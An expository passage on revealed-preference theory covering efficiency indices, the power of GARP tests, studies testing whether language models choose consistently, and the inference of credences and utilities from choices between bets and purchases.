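Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, show exactly what this number means. Whatever increasing and continuous utility function we attribute to the agent, on at least one occasion it could have reached the same utility for about a third less money. If (4, 1) is at least as good as (1, 4), the agent could have bought (4, 1) for €6 on the first occasion. If (4, 1) is worse, the agent could have bought (1, 4) for €6 on the second. For some such utility function, the agent could never have saved more than a third. One such function is the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, where a is the kilos of apples and b the kilos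 of pears. It gives both purchases a utility of 6, and no bundle with that utility costs less than €6 at either set of prices.

The money pump index, which Federico Echenique, SangMok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced in 2011, measures how much money a trader could extract from the agent. A trader could buy (4, 1) at the first prices and (1, 4) at the second, for €6 each, and sell each bundle to the agent at the prices the agent paid for it. The trader would make a profit of €6 on sales of €18, so the index is 1/3. For any cycle, we add up how much more the agent spent at each step than the next bundle would have cost, and divide by the agent's total spending. A record with several cycles has a value for each, and researchers report an average or the largest.

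The Houtman–Maks index is the smallest number of choices we must discard for the rest to pass. For the fruit buyer, it is one out of two. The index needs no prices, so it also works for forced choices, such as the earlier cycle of concert, film and walk, where it is one out of three. But it does not measure how much was at stake, so a reversal that cost the agent a cent counts as much as one that cost half its budget.

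The indices can disagree about which of two agents is less consistent. Suppose another agent spends €10 on (4, 8) at prices (0.5, 1) and €10 on (10, 0) at prices (1, 0.5). The other bundle would have cost €5 on the first occasion and €8 on the second. The cycle breaks when e falls below 0.8, so this agent has a better CCEI than the fruit buyer. Yet a trader could take €7 of its €20, or 35 per cent, slightly more than the fruit buyer would lose. The indices disagree because the CCEI depends only on the step of the cycle that is easiest to break, while the money pump index adds up all the steps.

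### Echenique's objection to the efficiency index

That second agent comes from Echenique (2021), *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, where its budgets are 1 instead of €10. Many empirical papers would describe its CCEI of 0.8 as a waste of 20 per cent of its income. Echenique replies that an agent wastes money only if it could have achieved the same thing for less, and that these papers never specify what that thing is. It can't be the utility that the agent maximized, because no utility function fits its choices. If it was just getting the same two bundles, the agent could have saved 35 per cent.

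Echenique also denies that an agent with a higher CCEI is necessarily more rational. In one of his examples, with the budgets converted to euros, Alice and Bob each buy apples and pears ten times. On odd occasions they have €30, apples cost €1 and pears €3. On even occasions they have €20 and both fruits cost €1. They always spend 90 per cent of the budget on one fruit and the rest on the other. Alice favours pears nine times and apples on the tenth occasion, while Bob favours pears on odd occasions and apples on even ones. Both have a CCEI of 0.8. When either of them bought 3 apples and 9 pears for €30, 18 apples and 2 pears would have cost €24. When either bought the second bundle for €20, the first would have cost €12. The CCEI is the larger of the two ratios, 24/30 and 12/20, and doesn't depend on how often the conflict occurs. The Houtman–Maks index separates the two agents, because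 we must discard one of Alice's choices but five of Bob's to make the rest consistent.

In another of Echenique's examples, an agent's CCEI rises from about 0.42 to 0.5 as the two sets of tastes it alternates between move further apart. He notes that the money pump index has the same fault. Unlike the comparison of Alice and Bob, the CCEI example depends on how we measure the distance between tastes.

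These objections don't undermine the exact cost interpretation, which Echenique recommends that researchers adopt. Polisson and Quah add that cost efficiency is a reasonable standard in its own right, since a shopper who overspends on groceries has less left for everything else. The index is also easy to compute, even for narrower theories such as expected utility. It is less suited to ranking agents, and no particular value separates rational from irrational behavior; Varian proposed a threshold of 0.95, but only for "sentimental reasons".

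A record can have a CCEI of 1 and still violate GARP. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Lanier and Quah, 2024) describes an agent that buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending €12 each time. The other bundle would have cost €9 on the first occasion and exactly €12 on the second. GARP fails, but any e below 1 removes the second comparison, so the CCEI is 1. If the agent had instead bought (3.99, 4.02) on the first occasion, the record would have passed, and an even smaller shift would have been enough. Because passing records can come this close to failing ones, no index that changes continuously with the choices can give a perfect score to all the records that satisfy GARP and to no others. Andrews proves that if the agent always spends its whole budget, an experimenter can avoid the problem by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, which makes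 the probability of an exact tie zero.

We can still learn something about preferences from a record that fails the test. Lanier and Quah count one bundle as robustly preferred to another if every utility function that fits the record well enough ranks it at least as high. Aguiar and Kashaev trained a forecasting model on simulated consumers who satisfied GARP, which reduced its error in predicting the 154 people's later choices by 17 to 31 per cent, depending on how far ahead it predicted. Most of those people had failed GARP, but their choices were similar enough to those of consistent consumers for the training to help.

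### How often random choices would pass

The economist Stephen Bronars proposed a standard check in 1987. We simulate agents that pick a point at random on each budget line, and calculate the share that violate GARP. This share is the power of the test against random choice.

The fruit buyer's two budgets make a weak test, which a random agent would pass with a probability of 8/9. The budget lines cross at (3, 3), and the agent violates GARP only if it buys less than three kilos of apples when apples are cheap and less than three kilos of pears when pears are cheap. It can buy up to nine kilos of the cheap fruit each time, so each of these purchases has a probability of 1/3, and both happen with a probability of 1/9.

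Some tests have no power. The agent in the previous section that bought (2, 2) at prices (1, 1) and (3, 0) at prices (1, 2) could not have failed. It had €4 on the first occasion and €3 on the second, and no bundle that used up the first budget was affordable on the second occasion, so no choices could have formed a cycle.

For forced choices, we can calculate the power directly. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between each pair of three outcomes avoids a cycle three times out of four. With ten outcomes, which make 45 pairs, it avoids a cycle about once in ten million times.

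Asking about more budgets makes a test harder to pass, but adding goods tends to make it easier. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible records that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. The proof assumes that relative prices stay within fixed bounds and keep varying across goods.

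To see why, suppose that between two occasions half of the goods double in price and the other half halve in price, while the budget stays the same. An agent that spreads its spending evenly over many goods would need 1.25 times its budget to buy its first bundle again on the second occasion. Its second bundle would also have cost 1.25 times the budget on the first occasion. Neither bundle was affordable when the agent bought the other, so the purchases reveal no preference between them. A violation requires the agent to concentrate its spending on goods that are cheaper on the other occasion, and random spending over many goods rarely has that pattern.

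The effect is large at realistic numbers of goods. Crawford and Tian simulated random purchases using the spread of prices in the grocery records of 2,100 households in Denver. With 10 purchases, more than 90 per cent of random records pass once there are 9 goods. With 50 purchases, 95 per cent pass when there are 20 goods. In a common experimental design with 25 budgets, nearly all random choosers fail when there are two goods, but 60 per cent pass when there are 20.

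An observer can recover some of the test's power by assuming that the agent's preferences within one group of goods don't depend on what it buys from the other groups. With 24 goods and 10 purchases, almost every random record satisfies GARP. If the goods form six groups of four and the choices must also be consistent within each group, at most 7 per cent pass. But a record may then fail just because the grouping was wrong.

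Power against random choice doesn't guarantee power against other kinds of inconsistency. Echenique imagines an agent that spends 98 per cent of its budget on the second of three goods, and then 98 per cent on the third. Suppose the third good at first costs a tenth as much as each of the others. If the second good is the cheap one on the next occasion, the agent's CCEI is about 0.2, but if the first good is, the agent passes. Random choosers would fail equally often in both cases, so an experimenter can't use Bronars's simulation to find out which pair of budgets would expose this agent.

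### GARP tests of language models

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the first GARP test of a language model. The model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT and is now several generations old. The prompt told it to act as a human decision maker and to choose what it liked most. In each run, the model made 25 choices, each time dividing 100 points between two goods at random prices. The goods were two risky assets, payments today and in a month, payments to itself and to another person, or meat and tomatoes. The model completed 100 runs for each of these four pairs, and 347 people took part in a parallel experiment.

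In the standard version, 357 of the 400 runs contained no violation at all. The test was demanding, since 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers failed it. But the model's scores fell when the researchers gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, or replaced the free division of points with a menu of 11 options from the same budget line. These were its average CCEIs, with those of people in the standard version for comparison:

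| Domain | People, standard version | GPT-3.5, standard version | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing with another person | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People's scores also fell under both changes, but by less. The near-perfect scores therefore apply to GPT-3.5 in one format. A later section covers the effects of wording and order. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) ran the risk and sharing tasks, again with 25 rounds, on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models, as a case study in how to run such experiments.

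Personas have had mixed effects. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as a young child or an elderly person, as someone with an elementary or a college education, and as a member of various other groups, but its scores did not noticeably change. According to Andrews, however, Wen found in 2025 that professional personas, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each set of questions, because there is no obvious reason to expect choices made in different roles to be consistent with each other.

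Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, extended the test to moral trade-offs with 39 models available in October 2024. The models rated five statements from 0 to 5, on questions such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone emotional harm, or to use personal data without consent for a large benefit to society. After one unrestricted round, each model faced 160 menus of 100 possible sets of answers and picked one set from each. Every menu started from an extreme position on all five statements and allowed a fixed total movement away from it, with movement on one statement counted double, so a model that moved further on one statement had to move less on the rest.

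A menu of 100 might leave out the answers that a model would have preferred, so even a consistent model could violate GARP. Seror therefore compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated records of random picks from the same menus. Two models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, scored higher than 99 per cent of the random records, and another five scored higher than 95 per cent. If all 39 models had picked at random, we would expect about two to score higher than 95 per cent. Seven is more than chance would predict, though one or two of them may have been lucky.

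Beating random choice is a much lower standard than being consistent. The lowest CCEI among the seven was 0.333, half the fruit buyer's. This score is hard to compare with GPT-3.5's 0.997 because 160 overlapping menus create far more opportunities for cycles than 25 budget lines, and the missing options may have lowered the scores.

### What a near-perfect score leaves open

GPT-3.5's scores in the standard version are good evidence that its choices in that format followed a stable ranking of bundles, or something very close to one. They don't show what the ranking was. In the sharing task, an agent has a CCEI of 1 if it always keeps everything, if it always gives everything away, or if it always spends half its points on each person, which maximizes the product of the two payments.

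To learn what the subjects preferred, Chen and colleagues had to fit a formula for utility to the choices. On a scale where 1 is pure selfishness and 0.5 is equal concern for both people, they estimated a weight of 0.512 for GPT-3.5 and 0.735 for the human subjects. The two had similar CCEIs in this task, 0.997 and 0.967, but very different attitudes to sharing. The estimates also depend on the formula, and passing GARP doesn't show that the formula is right.

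The moral estimates are weaker. For each of the seven models, Seror fitted a utility function with one ideal answer per statement, and the ideals fell near the middle of the scale, between 2.2 and 3.06. But random picks from these menus would also tend to produce ideals near the middle, so the estimates are little evidence of moderate views. The small model Llama 3.2-1B had answered 0 to all five statements in the free round, yet its estimated ideals ranged from 2.2 to 2.8. Seror cautions that even a model that answers consistently may only be imitating the moral discourse in its training data.

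The risk task also leaves the agent's credences open. It offered two accounts, only one of which would pay out, with a 50 per cent chance for each. An agent that always put all its points in the first account would satisfy GARP perfectly, even when the second offered more money per point. Such an agent might be certain that the first account will pay out, or it might not care about money it would receive if the second one did. GARP treats the accounts as two goods, like apples and pears, and does not use the probabilities. Maximizing expected utility is a stricter requirement and has its own test and index.

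## Credence and utility inferred together from choices between bets

When an agent bets on an uncertain event, such as the weather or a race, its choices depend on its credences as well as its utilities. If an observer offers the same prize on every bet, each choice limits only the credences. When the prizes vary, each choice limits credences and utilities jointly. The credence-utility pairs consistent with the choices can then form a set with curved edges, and the possible credences can fall into separate ranges with a gap between them.

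### Bets with the same prize

Suppose five horses, A, B, C, D and E, run a race that exactly one of them will win. An agent chooses between €100 if D wins and €100 if A or C wins, and a losing bet pays nothing. If nothing has utility 0 and €100 has utility r, the first bet is worth P(D) × r and the second is worth (P(A) + P(C)) × r. As long as the agent prefers €100 to nothing, r is positive and we can divide by it. Choosing D therefore shows that P(D) > P(A) + P(C). (In this section, we read each choice as a strict preference unless we say otherwise.)

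The method fails if the agent doesn't care about the prize. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, mentions agents in a state of nirvana, who think some events likelier than others but are indifferent between all prospects, so their bets would not show which events they think likelier. For agents who do want the prize, same-prize bets have a practical advantage over asking for numbers, because they require only comparisons of likelihood. According to Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, people's comparisons appear more reliable and more stable over time than their numerical estimates.

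Each same-prize choice gives a linear inequality in the credences alone. The credences that fit a record of such choices therefore form a convex set, so any mixture of two fitting credences also fits. Suppose only three horses, A, B and C, run, and the agent bets on A over B and on B over C. The fitting credences form a triangle whose corners assign A, B and C the probabilities (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The agent's credence in A can be anything between 1/3 and 1, so we can't tell whether it thinks A is likelier to win than to lose. But every credence in the triangle makes "A or C" likelier than "B or C", so we can predict that the agent would bet on "A or C" over "B or C".

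### A ranking of events that fits no credence

The statistician Bruno de Finetti conjectured around 1950 that a ranking of finitely many events fits some credence if it meets a few conditions. The ranking must compare every two events, without cycles. It must put the certain event above the impossible one, and no event below the impossible one. Adding the same state to two events that both lack it must not change which ranks higher. This last condition resembles Savage's sure-thing principle, since a state in which bets on both events win is no reason to prefer one bet to the other.

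Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959. In the version given by Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, the agent makes four choices between bets with the same prize:

- D over A or C
- B or C over A or D
- A or E over C or D
- A, C or D over B or E

If some credence fitted all four choices, the credences of the chosen bets would add up to more than those of the rejected bets. But the chosen bets include A, C and D twice each and B and E once each, and so do the rejected bets. The two totals are equal, so no credence fits all four choices.

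Any three of the four choices fit some credence, so an observer who checked them only two or three at a time would find no inconsistency. For example, the first three fit an agent that gives A and C a chance of 1/13 each, D 3/13, and B and E 4/13 each.

These choices can belong to a ranking that meets all of de Finetti's conditions. One such ranking starts from credences of 9 per cent for A, 18 for B, 16 for C, 25 for D and 32 for E, which make each of the four choices a tie, at 25, 34, 41 and 50 per cent. The only other ties come from adding the same horses to both sides of one of these four, and no three groups have the same total. The ranking follows the credences wherever two groups have different totals. It breaks the four ties as the agent chose, and breaks each tie with added horses the same way as the original tie. Since no three groups are tied, breaking the ties can't create a cycle.

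There is a cycle, but it is among differences in likelihood. Snow rearranges the choices to compare how much likelier one event is than another. If "A or E" is likelier than "C or D", then P(A) is greater than P(C or D) − P(E). Treating the other choices in the same way gives

P(A) > P(C or D) − P(E) > P(B) − P(A) > P(D) − P(C) > P(A).

In 1964 the logician Dana Scott stated a condition that excludes every case of this kind. It applies to any two lists of events of the same length, with repetitions allowed, such that each state belongs to as many events in the first list as in the second. If the agent ranks each event in the first list at least as high as the corresponding event in the second, it must rank the two events in each pair equally. A complete ranking of finitely many events fits a probability if and only if it meets this condition, puts the certain event above the impossible one,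 and puts nothing below the impossible one (van Eijck and Renne 2014, *Belief as Willingness to Bet*).

A set of forced choices usually compares only some of the events, and the answers can't show ties. Konek credits Adams and Fishburn with the condition for such a record. Some credence fits a record of strict choices between bets with the same prize if and only if there is no list of those choices, with repetitions allowed, in which at least as many rejected bets as chosen bets win in every state.

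If there is such a list, adding up the credences gives a contradiction, as it did for the five horses. For the converse, we write each choice as a list of numbers, one for each horse: 1 if the horse wins only the chosen bet, −1 if it wins only the rejected bet, and 0 otherwise. A credence fits if, for every choice, multiplying these numbers by the credences and adding the results gives a positive total. A standard theorem about separating convex sets says that if no credence fits, some weighted sum of the choices, with weights that are zero or positive and not all zero, has no positive entry for any horse. Since the entries are whole numbers, the weights can be whole numbers too, and a weight of three means listing a choice three times.

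The five-horse example is as small as it could be. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) reports that with fewer than five states, every ranking that meets de Finetti's conditions fits a probability, and that a strict ranking that meets them needs at least four comparisons to violate Scott's condition. With five states, some credence always fits if we allow ties where the agent expressed a strict preference, as the credences of 9, 18, 16, 25 and 32 per cent do here. With six states, some rankings don't fit any credence even if we allow such ties. De Finetti couldn't have repaired his conjecture by adding a few more rules, since no finite list of axioms about comparisons of events is enough for every number of states, as Ibeling and colleagues show.

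De Finetti knew that if the conjecture failed, he could repair it by assuming a supply of equally likely events, like the lottery tickets in Savage's construction, but he had hoped to avoid that assumption.

It is less clear whether an agent with such a ranking is irrational. Suppose it receives all four of the bets it chose. It will win €200 if A, C or D wins the race and €100 if B or E does. The four rejected bets would have paid the same amounts. The agent thought each bet it chose was better than the one it rejected, yet together its choices gained it nothing. Snow calls this less dramatic than a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and doesn't think the agent has broken any rule of rational belief. In his view, it has only used its beliefs badly in a task that calls for adding up chances. Either way, an observer can't describe the ranking with a single credence function.

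### When the prizes differ

Suppose an agent faces two acts. The first gives outcome x if it rains and y if it stays dry, and the second gives z if it rains and w if it stays dry. If p is its credence in rain, choosing the first act shows that

p · u(x) + (1 − p) · u(y) > p · u(z) + (1 − p) · u(w).

If an agent maximizes expected utility, the bet it chooses has at least as much expected utility as the bet it rejects. Every term in this inequality multiplies an unknown credence by an unknown utility. If we knew either the credences or the utilities, the inequality would be linear in the other. When we know neither, the pairs of credences and utilities that fit the agent's choices need not form a convex set.

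Choices with different prizes can conflict even when they contain no cycle of acts. Suppose an agent prefers €40 if it rains to €40 if it stays dry, but €100 if it stays dry to €100 if it rains. If more money is better, the first choice shows that the agent thinks rain is more likely than dry weather, and the second shows the reverse. Shapiro (1977), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Expected Utility Maximization*, uses a similar set of choices to explain that a test should detect conflicts between the judgments of likelihood that choices reveal.

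When they do agree, we can work out which pairs fit. Let nothing have utility 0 and €100 utility 1, and write u for the utility of €40. We assume only that more money is better, so u lies between 0 and 1. The agent makes two choices:

1. It takes €100 if it rains over €40 for certain, so p > u.
2. It takes €40 for certain over €100 if it stays dry, so u > 1 − p.

Together, the choices imply that p > 1 − p, so the agent's credence in rain is above 1/2, even though we never asked it to compare two bets with the same prize. The choices don't limit u unless we also know something about p. If p is 0.99, u can be anything between 0.01 and 0.99, but if p is 0.6, u must be between 0.4 and 0.6. The pairs (p, u) that fit the choices form a triangle with corners at (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

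Next we offer the agent a choice between €40 if it rains and €100 if it stays dry. The first bet is worth pu and the second is worth 1 − p, so if the agent takes the first, pu > 1 − p. Since u is less than p, pu is less than p², so p² must be greater than 1 − p. This holds only if p is greater than (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The choice therefore raises the lower limit on the agent's credence in rain from 0.5 to about 0.618, but u can still be anything between 0 and 1.

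If the agent instead takes the €100 bet, then pu < 1 − p. The range of p is still 1/2 to 1, but u must now be below 0.618, because u is less than p and therefore u² < pu < 1 − p < 1 − u.

The pairs that fit this last record don't form a convex set. The agent could have p = 0.6 and u = 0.59, or p = 0.9 and u = 0.11. The midpoint of these two pairs is p = 0.75 and u = 0.35. An agent with that pair would value the €40 bet at 0.2625 and the €100 bet at 0.25, so it would give the opposite answer to the third question. An observer who averaged the fitting pairs could therefore report a credence and a utility that contradict the record.

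### What separate ranges hide

As with the single bet on rain, separate ranges for credence and utility include pairs that the choices rule out. The pairs that fit the choices may fill only a small part of the rectangle that the two ranges form.

| Record | Range of p | Range of u | Share of the rectangle that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two choices | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% |
| Then €40 if it rains | 0.618 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 55% |
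| Then €100 if it stays dry | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.618 | 13% |

The lost information matters most when the observer later learns something else about the agent. Suppose the agent took the €100 bet in the third question, and the observer then learns from separate evidence that its credence in rain is 0.9. The inequalities now require u, the utility of €40, to be greater than 0.1 and pu to be less than 0.1, so u is between 0.1 and about 0.111. The ranges alone would still allow any utility up to 0.618, because they omit the close link between utility and credence that the three choices had already established at high values of p. If the agent's credence were 0.55, the same choices would put u between 0.45 and 0.55.

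A set of credence-utility pairs can represent either an observer's ignorance or an agent's own incomplete preferences. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, gives axioms under which a set of expected utilities represents the preferences of an agent that leaves some options unranked. With two further axioms about utility across states, these become pairs of credence and utility. Konek describes a similar approach to beliefs, on which an agent thinks one event at least as likely as another exactly when every credence in its set agrees. Forced choices can't easily separate the two interpretations, because an agent with no view about whether €40 is better than the bet on rain still has to pick one, and its choice looks like that of an agent with a definite preference.

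### Credences with a gap between them

In the examples with money, we assumed that we knew which prizes were better. Without such knowledge, the possible credences can fall into separate intervals. One of Shapiro's examples shows this, and we can retell it with three outings, a concert, a film and a visit to a museum. They all take place indoors, so we assume that the weather doesn't affect how much the agent enjoys them. The agent makes three choices between plans that depend on the weather:

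| Question | Chosen plan | Rejected plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concert if rain, film if dry | Museum if rain, concert if dry |
| 2 | Museum if rain, film if dry | Film if rain, concert if dry |
| 3 | Concert if rain, film if dry | Film if rain, concert if dry |

Let c, f and m be the utilities of the concert, the film and the museum. It is convenient to replace the credence p with the odds of dry weather against rain, ρ = (1 − p)/p. Dividing the first inequality by p gives c + ρf > m + ρc, and the other two change in the same way. The first choice then puts an upper limit on m and the second a lower limit:

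c + ρf − ρc > m > f + ρc − ρf.

Some value of m satisfies both if and only if the upper limit is greater than the lower one, which simplifies to (c − f)(1 − 2ρ) > 0. The third choice requires (c − f)(1 − ρ) > 0.

If the agent prefers the concert to the film, c − f is positive, so ρ must be below 1/2 and the credence in rain must be above 2/3. If it prefers the film, c − f is negative, so ρ must be above 1 and the credence in rain must be below 1/2. The choices therefore rule out every credence from 1/2 to 2/3. Reporting only the lowest and highest possible values would give a range from 0 to 1, wrongly suggesting that the choices revealed nothing about the agent's credence. Asking the agent to choose between a guaranteed concert and a guaranteed film would show which side of the gap its credence is on.

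### How complicated the limits on credence can be

In 1978, Marcel Richter and Leonard Shapiro worked out exactly which limits a finite record of strict choices can place on the odds when there are two states. If a record fits some pair of credences and utilities, it confines the odds to a finite number of open intervals whose ends are zero, infinity or algebraic numbers, which are solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. Conversely, for any finite collection of open intervals with such ends, some finite record confines the odds to exactly those intervals. For example, a record can confine the odds to values between √2 and √3, but no record can produce an interval that ends at π, because π is not algebraic.

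The intervals are open because a strict preference still holds after a small enough change in credence or utility. As Shapiro notes, if one pair of credence and utility functions fits a finite record of strict choices, so does every pair sufficiently close to it. Such a record therefore cannot determine a unique credence or utility function, even after we fix the zero and unit of utility.

The limit of 0.618 came from a quadratic equation, and each prize added to the chain raises the degree of the equation by one. Suppose an agent takes €60 if it rains over €100 if it stays dry, €40 if it rains over €60 if it stays dry, and €20 if it rains over €40 if it stays dry. If €100 has utility 1, the first choice implies that the utility of €60 is above ρ, the second that the utility of €40 is above ρ², and the third that the utility of €20 is above ρ³. Suppose the agent also takes €100 if it rains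 over a bet that pays €20 if it rains and €100 if it stays dry. Then the utility of €20 is below 1 − ρ. The odds must therefore satisfy ρ³ < 1 − ρ, so ρ is below about 0.682 and the credence in rain is above about 0.594.

The theorem shows that finitely many choices can confine a credence to as narrow an interval as we like, without a lottery whose tickets the agent regards as equally likely. But it doesn't guarantee that an observer can obtain those choices from a given agent, because they depend on the agent's utilities for the prizes on offer. No set of questions that uses only outcomes with utilities of 1, 10, 100 and so on, as in the earlier example, could narrow the interval between 0.55 and 0.85 any further. A later section discusses which questions are worth asking.

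### Shapiro's finite condition

Shapiro also found a condition that determines, in a finite number of steps, whether any pair fits a record. It extends Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a standard method for solving linear inequalities by removing the unknowns one at a time. We used the same method to remove the utility of the museum.

First, we move all the terms of each inequality to one side and collect the terms for each outcome. The third choice between outings, for instance, becomes (1 − ρ)c − (1 − ρ)f > 0. The coefficient of each utility depends only on the odds. We then repeat the following steps for each outcome in turn:

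1. Suppose, for each inequality, that the outcome's coefficient is positive, negative or zero.
2. If the coefficient is zero, keep the inequality and drop the outcome from it.
3. For every pair of inequalities in which one coefficient is positive and the other negative, multiply each inequality by the size of the other's coefficient and add the results. The outcome cancels, which leaves a new inequality about the remaining outcomes.

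If all the nonzero coefficients of an outcome's utility have the same sign, we can discard the inequalities that contain them, since a high enough or low enough utility satisfies them all. Some pair of credences and utilities fits the record if and only if we can choose the signs so that a single positive value of ρ gives every coefficient its chosen sign and the process never produces the contradiction 0 > 0.

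For the outings, removing the museum leaves (1 − 2ρ)c − (1 − 2ρ)f > 0 and (1 − ρ)c − (1 − ρ)f > 0. If 1 − 2ρ and 1 − ρ have opposite signs, removing the concert gives the contradiction 0 > 0. If either is zero, its inequality is already 0 > 0. So both must be positive or both negative, which gives the two intervals we found before.

Shapiro proves the theorem for two states and notes that the method would work for any finite number of states. But each round can double the highest power of ρ, so a record with ten outcomes can lead to polynomials of degree 512 in the last round.

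Besides a way to compute the answer, Shapiro hoped for a condition that, like the ban on cycles, seems reasonable in itself and doesn't just restate the theory. He therefore interprets the powers of ρ as odds for repeated states. For example, if each day's weather is independent and has the same chances, ρ² is the odds of two dry days against two rainy ones. Each supposed sign then corresponds to a further choice that the agent would have to make consistently. Shapiro (1979) emphasizes in *Conditions for Expected Utility Maximization* that there are only finitely many of these new choices and that they don't involve utility.

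This interpretation suits coin tosses better than elections, which can't be repeated, and many defenders of subjective probability want to apply it to such events. Shapiro admits that, judged by his own criteria, the theory is "surely a failure". But his conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so any other sufficient conditions would have to imply them. He takes this as evidence, though not proof, that no theory of finite records could meet his criteria much better. An observer who only wants to know which pairs fit can do the algebra without the interpretation.

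### Computing the fitting pairs

For same-prize bets, a computer can test whether any credences fit the recorded choices by linear programming, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. The same method gives the lowest and highest credence the agent could have in a given event.

With two states and different prizes, one approach is to fix the odds, which makes all the inequalities linear in the utilities. A computer then checks whether any utilities satisfy them, and repeats the check for other odds. Shapiro objects to relying on this approach alone because there are infinitely many odds to try. Checking a grid of values could miss a narrow interval of odds that work.

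Elimination produces a finite list of polynomials in ρ, and whether any utilities fit can change only where one of these polynomials equals zero. For the outings, this happens at 1/2 and 1, so it is enough to test one value in each interval between and beyond these points, such as 1/4, 3/4 and 2. Some utilities fit at 1/4 and 2, but none fit at 3/4. To find the pairs of odds and utilities that fit, and not just the odds, we keep the limits on each utility found during elimination, such as the two limits on m.

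With three or more states, several credences are unknown, as well as the utilities. The logician Alfred Tarski published a general method in 1951 for deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution, and it covers every finite record of choices between acts with finitely many states and outcomes. Shapiro found the method hard to apply and couldn't turn it into reasonable conditions on an agent's behaviour.

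Ibeling and colleagues found that multiplication makes a similar difference in formal languages for reasoning about probability. If a language can express only sums and comparisons of probabilities, deciding whether some assignment of probabilities makes a statement true is as hard as the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If the language can also express conditional probability or independence, both of which involve products, the problem is as hard as deciding whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers. Computer scientists conjecture that the second problem is harder than the first.

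Statements that multiply probabilities can also force a probability to be irrational. In an example from Ibeling and colleagues, "A and B" has probability 1/2, and the probability of A given B equals the probability of B. The probability of B must then be 1/√2. Statements that only compare and add probabilities never do this, because if any probabilities satisfy them, some rational ones do. With strict choices between bets, an irrational number like 0.618… can be an endpoint of the range of credences that fit the choices, but never the only credence that fits.

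When there are too many states and outcomes for an exact method, an observer can guess the utilities, solve for the credences, and then adjust each in turn to look for a pair that fits the record. Finding such a pair proves that the record fits the theory, but the search can fail even when such a pair exists, because it may have started from a bad initial guess.

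## A test of subjective expected utility on finite purchase data

Choices between bets with different prizes produce inequalities that mix unknown credences with unknown utilities and soon become hard to solve. Purchases can be much easier to analyse. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) gives an exact test of subjective expected utility for risk-averse agents that divide a budget among uncertain payments.

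Suppose an agent has points to spend on two kinds of claim. A rain claim pays €1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, and a dry claim pays €1 if it stays dry. We write (3, 2) for a purchase of three rain claims and two dry claims. This purchase pays €3 if it rains and €2 if it doesn't. If rain claims cost 2 points and dry claims cost 1, the prices are (2, 1) and the purchase costs 8 points. Subjective expected utility requires more than GARP, because one credence and one utility function for money, the same in both states, must explain every purchase.

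### From products to sums

Let xₜ(s) be the number of claims on state s that the agent buys on occasion t, and pₜ(s) the price of each. We write μ(s) for the agent's credence in s, because p denotes prices. The agent's marginal utility u′ is the rate at which its utility rises with money.

One more claim on state s would raise the agent's expected utility by about μ(s) × u′(xₜ(s)), and one more point buys 1/pₜ(s) of a claim. If the last point did more for expected utility in one state than in another, the agent could do better by moving it there. At the best purchase, the last point must therefore add the same amount, λₜ, in every state:

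μ(s) · u′(xₜ(s)) = λₜ · pₜ(s).

(If the agent buys no claims on a state, the left side can be smaller than the right. If utility has a kink at xₜ(s), u′ can be any slope between those on either side.)

The observer sees the price but not the other three quantities. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log μ(s) + log u′(xₜ(s)) − log λₜ = log pₜ(s).

The remaining conditions come from risk aversion. A risk-averse agent has a concave utility function, so marginal utility never rises as the agent gets more money. Therefore, log u′ must be no higher at a larger payout than at a smaller one. These inequalities are linear in the unknown logarithms too, so linear programming can find a solution or show that there isn't one. For 50 purchases of three kinds of claim, there are 203 unknowns, namely 150 marginal utilities, 50 λs and three credences. Given any solution, Echenique and Saito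 construct a concave utility function with the required slopes. Because it is concave, a purchase that satisfies the equations is the best one the agent could afford.

Logarithms don't help with the bets in the previous section. The expected utility of a bet is a sum of products, such as p · u(x) + (1 − p) · u(y), and the logarithm of a sum doesn't separate into simpler terms. The method also doesn't extend easily to agents that receive several goods in each state, because concavity then requires more than falling marginal utility, and taking logarithms destroys the extra conditions.

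### What two purchases reveal

Suppose the agent buys (3, 2) at prices (2, 1). The equations are μ(rain) · u′(3) = 2λ₁ and μ(dry) · u′(2) = λ₁. Dividing the first by the second gives

μ(rain)/μ(dry) = 2 · u′(2)/u′(3).

Since u′(2) is at least u′(3), the odds of rain are at least 2 to 1, so the agent's credence in rain is at least 2/3. It bought more of the claim with the higher price, which a risk-averse agent would do only if it thought rain was sufficiently likely.

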